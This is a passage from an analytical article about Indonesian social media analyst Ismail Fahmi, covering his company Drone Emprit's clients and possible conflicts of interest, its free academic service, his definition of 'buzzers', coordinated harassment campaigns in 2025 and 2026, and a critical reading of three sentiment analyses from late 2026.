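The study documents these reactions well, but it can't show how common they were, because Legowo picked the examples. It also treats #TurunkanJokowi as disinformation based on Drone Emprit's analysis. A call for a president to step down is a demand, so it can't be false in the way a report of deaths can, but the impression that the students were making it might have been misleading. Legowo did not check Fahmi's findings against independent data, so the study is evidence about Fahmi's reputation but not his accuracy.

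### Who pays, and who gets analysed

By the time of Legowo's study, PT Media Kernels Indonesia had more than 70 clients and was marketing its products to government bodies, businesses, non-profit organisations and educational institutions. Legowo says that Astramaya, a start-up that analyses news and social media, uses the company's software. Dewi and Sulaiman reported in 2018 that Astramaya had spent around 23 billion rupiah (1.66 million dollars) on hardware and a software licence. They do not name the software's supplier or give a separate price for the licence, so the figure does not show how much Fahmi's company earned.

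They also do not give his fees. Some firms in the business told them that a basic service cost at least 40 million rupiah a month, or about 2,900 dollars at the article's exchange rate.

Fahmi shares much of his work for free. By June 2022 he had put 305 presentations and eight other documents on the file-sharing site SlideShare for anyone to download. Universitas Islam Indonesia offers researchers free access through Drone Emprit Academic. The Jakarta Post's *Who are the real foreign agents* (2026) cites his most recent collaboration with news organisations, a joint study with Tempo, Kompas, Suara.com and Tribunnews.

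The free analyses probably help to sell the paid service, although they promote Fahmi more than the brand. In 2022 his personal Twitter account had 125,000 followers, while Drone Emprit's official account had 2,709 and had not posted since 2019. The project's online shop earned little. Legowo found that it had sold 17 copies of Fahmi's book *Membaca Indonesia* ("Reading Indonesia") and five T-shirts.

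A company that sells analysis to governments and also publishes analyses of politics has an obvious conflict of interest. Dewi and Sulaiman quote Fahmi among consultants hired by political actors but name none of his clients. Their article shows why a client's identity can matter. In 2016 the political party Perindo used big data to track down a Twitter user who had accused its chairman of using his media company against a former governor of Jakarta. The party then reported the user to the police for defamation. The article does not connect Fahmi with that case, but he uses a similar technique to find influential accounts when he analyses hoaxes.

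Consultancies in this market generally keep their clients' names secret. Media Kernels seems to have been more open, since Legowo's references include a page on its website headed "Our Clients". Such a list helps readers spot possible conflicts of interest, but to judge a particular analysis they would also need to know whether a client had asked for it or had a stake in the result.

The news site Rest of World published a favourable profile of Fahmi in 2021. Werdmuller (2021) reproduces a passage from it in his blog post *How one coder became Indonesia’s misinformation guru*. The passage acknowledges that the same organisations could be Fahmi's clients or his targets, but says that to most observers he "successfully treads the line" between their interests. That is a journalist's impression, and the hostile replies Legowo collected the following year suggest that Fahmi's standing was less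 secure among Twitter users. Competitors have also had doubts about the tool.

Fahmi answers that he sides with the data. Drone Emprit's motto is "We don't claim to be neutral, but we insist on being truthful". This is more candid than claiming to have no opinions, and it gives critics a fair standard, since they can check whether a published finding is true. It is a weaker reply to the user who asked why Fahmi had not examined the campaign for a third term, because an analyst can publish only true findings and still favour one side by choosing which hashtags to investigate.

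He has also said that he lost a client over a finding he published. If so, he was willing to accept a commercial loss at least once. But this is his own account, and there would be no public record of any analysis he withheld for a client's sake.

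## University work and public commentary

Besides running the company, Fahmi has taught at Universitas Islam Indonesia (UII) in Yogyakarta. The 2023 biography from Les Rencontres Économiques confirms this but gives no department, academic rank or starting year, and it is unclear whether he still teaches there in 2026. According to the biography, his research interests include digital libraries, plagiarism detection and social network analysis, and he wants to promote "data-driven literacy" among the public. His main project with the university, Drone Emprit Academic, serves that aim.

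### Free data for students and journalists

Students, researchers and journalists can use Drone Emprit Academic without paying. Few students could afford commercial monitoring.

Drone Emprit Academic opened in 2019 at the latest. Arianto (2020) used it in *Pemanfaatan Aplikasi Drone Emprit Academic dalam Menganalisis Opini Publik di Media Sosial* to study how Indonesians behave online when a new issue arises. The paper's reference list dates the university's web portal to 2019, but authors often date a website by the year they consulted it, so the portal may be older.

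Madu (2021) used Drone Emprit Academic to study how people used the Indonesian foreign ministry's Twitter account. A search for #BDF2019, the hashtag for the 2019 session of the Bali Democracy Forum, an annual meeting hosted by the ministry, returned 1,088 conversations from five days. A researcher could check the software's labels on that many posts by hand, which is hardly possible with the hundreds of thousands of posts in a national controversy.

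In *Identification of Social Symptoms Using the Drone Emprit Academic*, Adji, Bashith and colleagues (2019) proposed using the service in teaching as well, to support statistical literacy, with social problems discussed on Twitter as the material. This use comes closest to Fahmi's stated aim. The free version, like the commercial one, misses everyone who doesn't post, which limits its use for research on public opinion, the subject named in Arianto's title.

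Some academic studies that mention Drone Emprit did not use the free version. Insani's thesis on election hoaxes used the main system. *Analisis Drone Emprit Kenaikan Harga BBM 2022* (Nuzila, 2023) examined reactions to a rise in fuel prices and the government's role in informing the public about it, but refers only to "Drone Emprit" and does not specify the free version. Counting every paper with that name in the title would overstate how much research the free service has supported.

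These studies relied on Twitter, and in 2021 researchers with programming skills could also get its data without Fahmi's software. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (2021) collected tweets directly through Twitter's search interface, using four hashtags from a campaign against investment in alcohol. Twitter, now called X, ended free access to that interface in 2023, which probably made a free university service more valuable to researchers but also more expensive to run. It is unclear whether Drone Emprit Academic still supplies data from X. Drone Emprit's analyses from late 2026 include X, so the main system has kept some form of access.

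### Talks at Muhammadiyah events

Fahmi has spoken at events of Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Islamic organisations. In September 2021 he took part in an online seminar that its Institute of Wisdom and Public Policy held on buzzers. On 26 August 2023 he spoke at a joint anniversary of two of its East Java media outlets, the news site PWMU.CO and the magazine *Matan*. According to PWMU.CO (2023), he told the hosts that the site was very productive but did too little to sell itself.

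News reports of both events introduce him as the founder of Drone Emprit and Media Kernels Indonesia. The invitations show that people in Muhammadiyah valued his expertise, but not that he held an office there.

### What Fahmi means by a buzzer

By the time of the seminar, Fahmi had been speaking about organised manipulation for at least two years. The bibliography site csauthors.net lists a keynote he gave at a computing conference in 2019, on how to detect and visualise the "cyber troops" that shaped public opinion while parliament was revising the law on the KPK, Indonesia's anti-corruption commission. (The site also credits him with papers on biodiesel and industrial chemicals, which probably belong to a namesake.)

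The seminar took place on 30 September 2021. Rahmawati (2021), in *Drone Emprit Founder Dissects Problems Surrounding 'Buzzers'*, reports that Fahmi defined buzzers as cyber troops who manipulate opinion on social media through computational propaganda, which relies on bots, algorithms or other automation. He described cyber troops as online communities controlled by governments, armed forces, political parties or large industries. He said their structure included influencers, buzzers and teams of fans who amplify the message.

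In everyday Indonesian, a buzzer is an account or person, often paid, that pushes a message. Fahmi's definition is narrower in that it requires automation, which excludes people who write paid posts by hand. This affects which accounts an analyst counts. Most Indonesians would call twenty students paid to post from their phones buzzers, but a search for bots would miss them. The definition is also slightly inconsistent, because it equates buzzers with cyber troops and then treats them as one group within the troops.

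Fahmi also said that buzzing had become a profession, mostly because of automation. The connection is plausible, because a person who can run many accounts at once has a service to sell. But Rahmawati's report contains no figures on how many people do this work or what they earn, so the claim rests on Fahmi's experience. His statement that political actors use large numbers of bots has better support. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* cites an Oxford Internet Institute publication that found bots to be common in Indonesian political discussion. The institute's publication was more cautious about who was behind them, saying only that the government might be using them to defend policies and attack the opposition.

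Fahmi saw a danger that one side could use buzzers not only to manipulate opinion but also to harass opponents, smear them or deliberately divide the public. He found buzzers hard to expose because they hide behind false names and disguise the pattern of their work. He proposed more research into their methods and more public education, so that people would learn to recognize when buzzers are targeting them and which reports are hoaxes.

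### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Amnesty International's *Indonesia* (May 2026) summarises its report *Building up Imaginary Enemies*, which documents how such campaigns affected the activists, academics and journalists they called "foreign agents" after President Prabowo Subianto took office in October 2024. In most cases, hundreds of accounts posted identical videos, pictures or messages in quick succession. On 17 May 2025, for example, several anonymous accounts on X published the same picture within an hour, with slightly different captions. It showed the financier George Soros looming over the offices of the news organisation Tempo.

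This fits Fahmi's description of coordinated accounts working behind false names. It also shows a limit of the SNA map, where accounts that upload the same picture separately would not be linked. An analyst has to find them by comparing the pictures and posting times. A match shows coordination but not automation, since people sharing a folder of pictures could produce the same result.

Dozens of accounts that presented themselves as part of the Indonesian military and hundreds of anonymous accounts took part in the campaigns against Andrie Yunus, the deputy coordinator of the human rights organisation KontraS. Yunus had helped lead protests against a revision of the military law. In March 2026, after months of these posts, he suffered severe burns in an acid attack in Jakarta. State investigations led to the arrest of four military officers.

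Amnesty International concludes that the authorities, including the military, use online disinformation against their critics. The accounts' own descriptions are weak evidence for this, because anybody can put a regiment's badge on a profile. The arrests are stronger evidence of military involvement in the violence, but they do not establish who ran the accounts. Fahmi's definition of cyber troops is also hard to apply, because it depends on who controls them, and posts alone seldom reveal that.

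The attack on Yunus also shows a serious gap in Fahmi's proposals, which consist of research and public education. After the arrests, coordinated videos accused Yunus of having staged the assault to attract foreign money. Similarly, after someone sent Tempo's newsroom a severed pig's head and later packages of decapitated rats, posts called the threats a stunt. Exposing a falsehood may persuade many readers, but in these cases it did not stop the people spreading it or make their targets safer.

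Amnesty International puts more of the responsibility on the government and the platforms. Most of the posts it documented stayed online for months, and some for more than a year. Amnesty blames weak moderation and algorithms that favour posts that attract the most reactions. It calls on Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube to assess the risks in Indonesia specifically and compensate people they have harmed. Only TikTok replied to Amnesty's findings, promising more monitoring. Rahmawati's short report of the seminar mentions no demands by Fahmi on the platforms, though he may have made some.

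His more recent views on platform regulation, AI and AI-generated content are unclear, though these subjects have become more pressing in Indonesia. Wisesa (2026), in *Pemerintah Mau Batasi Akun Anonim, Daftar Medsos Pakai KTP-Nomor HP*, reported on 1 September that the government was considering limits on anonymous accounts. Users might have to register with a telephone number or identity card, which the government hoped would reduce hoaxes and fraud. Fahmi complained in 2021 that buzzers hide behind names, but he was arguing for research and education, so he should not be counted as a supporter of such a rule. Registration would also make anonymous critics easier to identify, and Amnesty International found that Indonesian law is more likely to be used to prosecute critics than to protect people targeted by disinformation.

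### Three analyses from late 2026

Drone Emprit still provides the press with figures on the main political disputes. The news site IDN Times reported three of its analyses between October and December 2026. *Drone Emprit Ungkap Respons Publik Usai Putusan MK Soal Gibran* (Fadhliansyah, 2026) covered a lawsuit over the election of Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the vice president at the time. *Sentimen Negatif Kasus Penyadapan Prabowo Capai 33,5 Persen* (Ariesta, 2026) covered the alleged wiretapping of President Prabowo, a case whose suspects include the former national police chief Listyo Sigit. *Warganet Beri Sentimen Negatif soal Kasus Penyadapan ke Makar* (Nafian, 2026) covered the accusation of treason that arose from that case.

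| | Gibran lawsuit | Wiretapping case | Treason case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 10 September to 6 October | 3 to 10 November | 4 to 30 November |
| Social media posts | 93,411, including news items | 322,184 | 629,206 |
| News items | Included above | 25,050 | 43,320 |
| Positive | 51.1% | 15.5% | 45.8% |
| Neutral | 25.8% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Negative | 23.1% | 35.8% | 47.3% |

The wiretapping percentages cover only social media, and the neutral figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two. All three analyses covered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Threads and online news. IDN Times credits them to Drone Emprit as an organisation. The wiretapping analysis appeared as a thread on X, but it is unclear whether Fahmi or a colleague wrote it, or who presented the other two analyses.

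The data in the Gibran analysis end on 6 October, the day the Constitutional Court declared the lawsuit inadmissible, so nearly all of the 93,411 posts and articles must have come before the ruling or on the day itself. They show how interest grew during the case, although the headline describes the public's response after the ruling. The daily count reached 8,360 on 25 September and peaked at 9,325 on the day of the ruling. On X the peak came earlier, on 3 October, helped by a clip of Justice Saldi Isra questioning an education ministry official about school documents. Fadhliansyah also correctly reports an increase of more than 800 times compared with the period before the lawsuit, but this figure is not very informative because the starting point was only 113 mentions.

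"Positive" in this analysis means favourable to the lawsuit, so a positive post was usually unfavourable to Gibran. This explains how most of the classified posts could be positive while the dominant emotion was anger. On X, 65 per cent of posts favoured the lawsuit, while opinion on Instagram was more evenly divided, so the overall figure of 51.1 per cent depends partly on how many posts came from each platform.

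The 33.5 per cent negative share in the headline on the wiretapping case combines news items with social media posts. News items were 89.9 per cent neutral, which lowered the overall negative share from the 35.8 per cent on social media. According to Ariesta, the analysis measured sentiment towards the legal process. Many people welcomed the naming of suspects but doubted that the police could investigate their own former chief independently. Others asked how officials had been able to misuse the state's wiretapping equipment, and whether other agencies were doing the same. These concerns are more informative than the percentage, since a negative post could be directed at the suspects, the investigators or the whole system.

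In the treason case, the difference between negative and positive posts was only 1.5 percentage points. Critics suspected that the authorities were using the case for political ends or as a distraction, and some feared for freedom of expression. Supporters of the prosecution also wanted transparency and the names of whoever had ordered the wiretapping. Drone Emprit's keywords ranged from the names of suspects to general words like "president" and "palace", so the result depends heavily on how the analysts combined them.

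The rise in negative posts from 35.8 to 47.3 per cent between the two November analyses does not show that opinion was hardening, because the analysts probably selected different posts or measured attitudes to a different question. The first analysis implies about 157,000 neutral posts on social media from 3 to 10 November, while the second implies only about 43,000 from 4 to 30 November. If both were right about the same set of posts, more than 110,000 neutral posts would have appeared on 3 November alone, although discussion on X did not peak until the following day.
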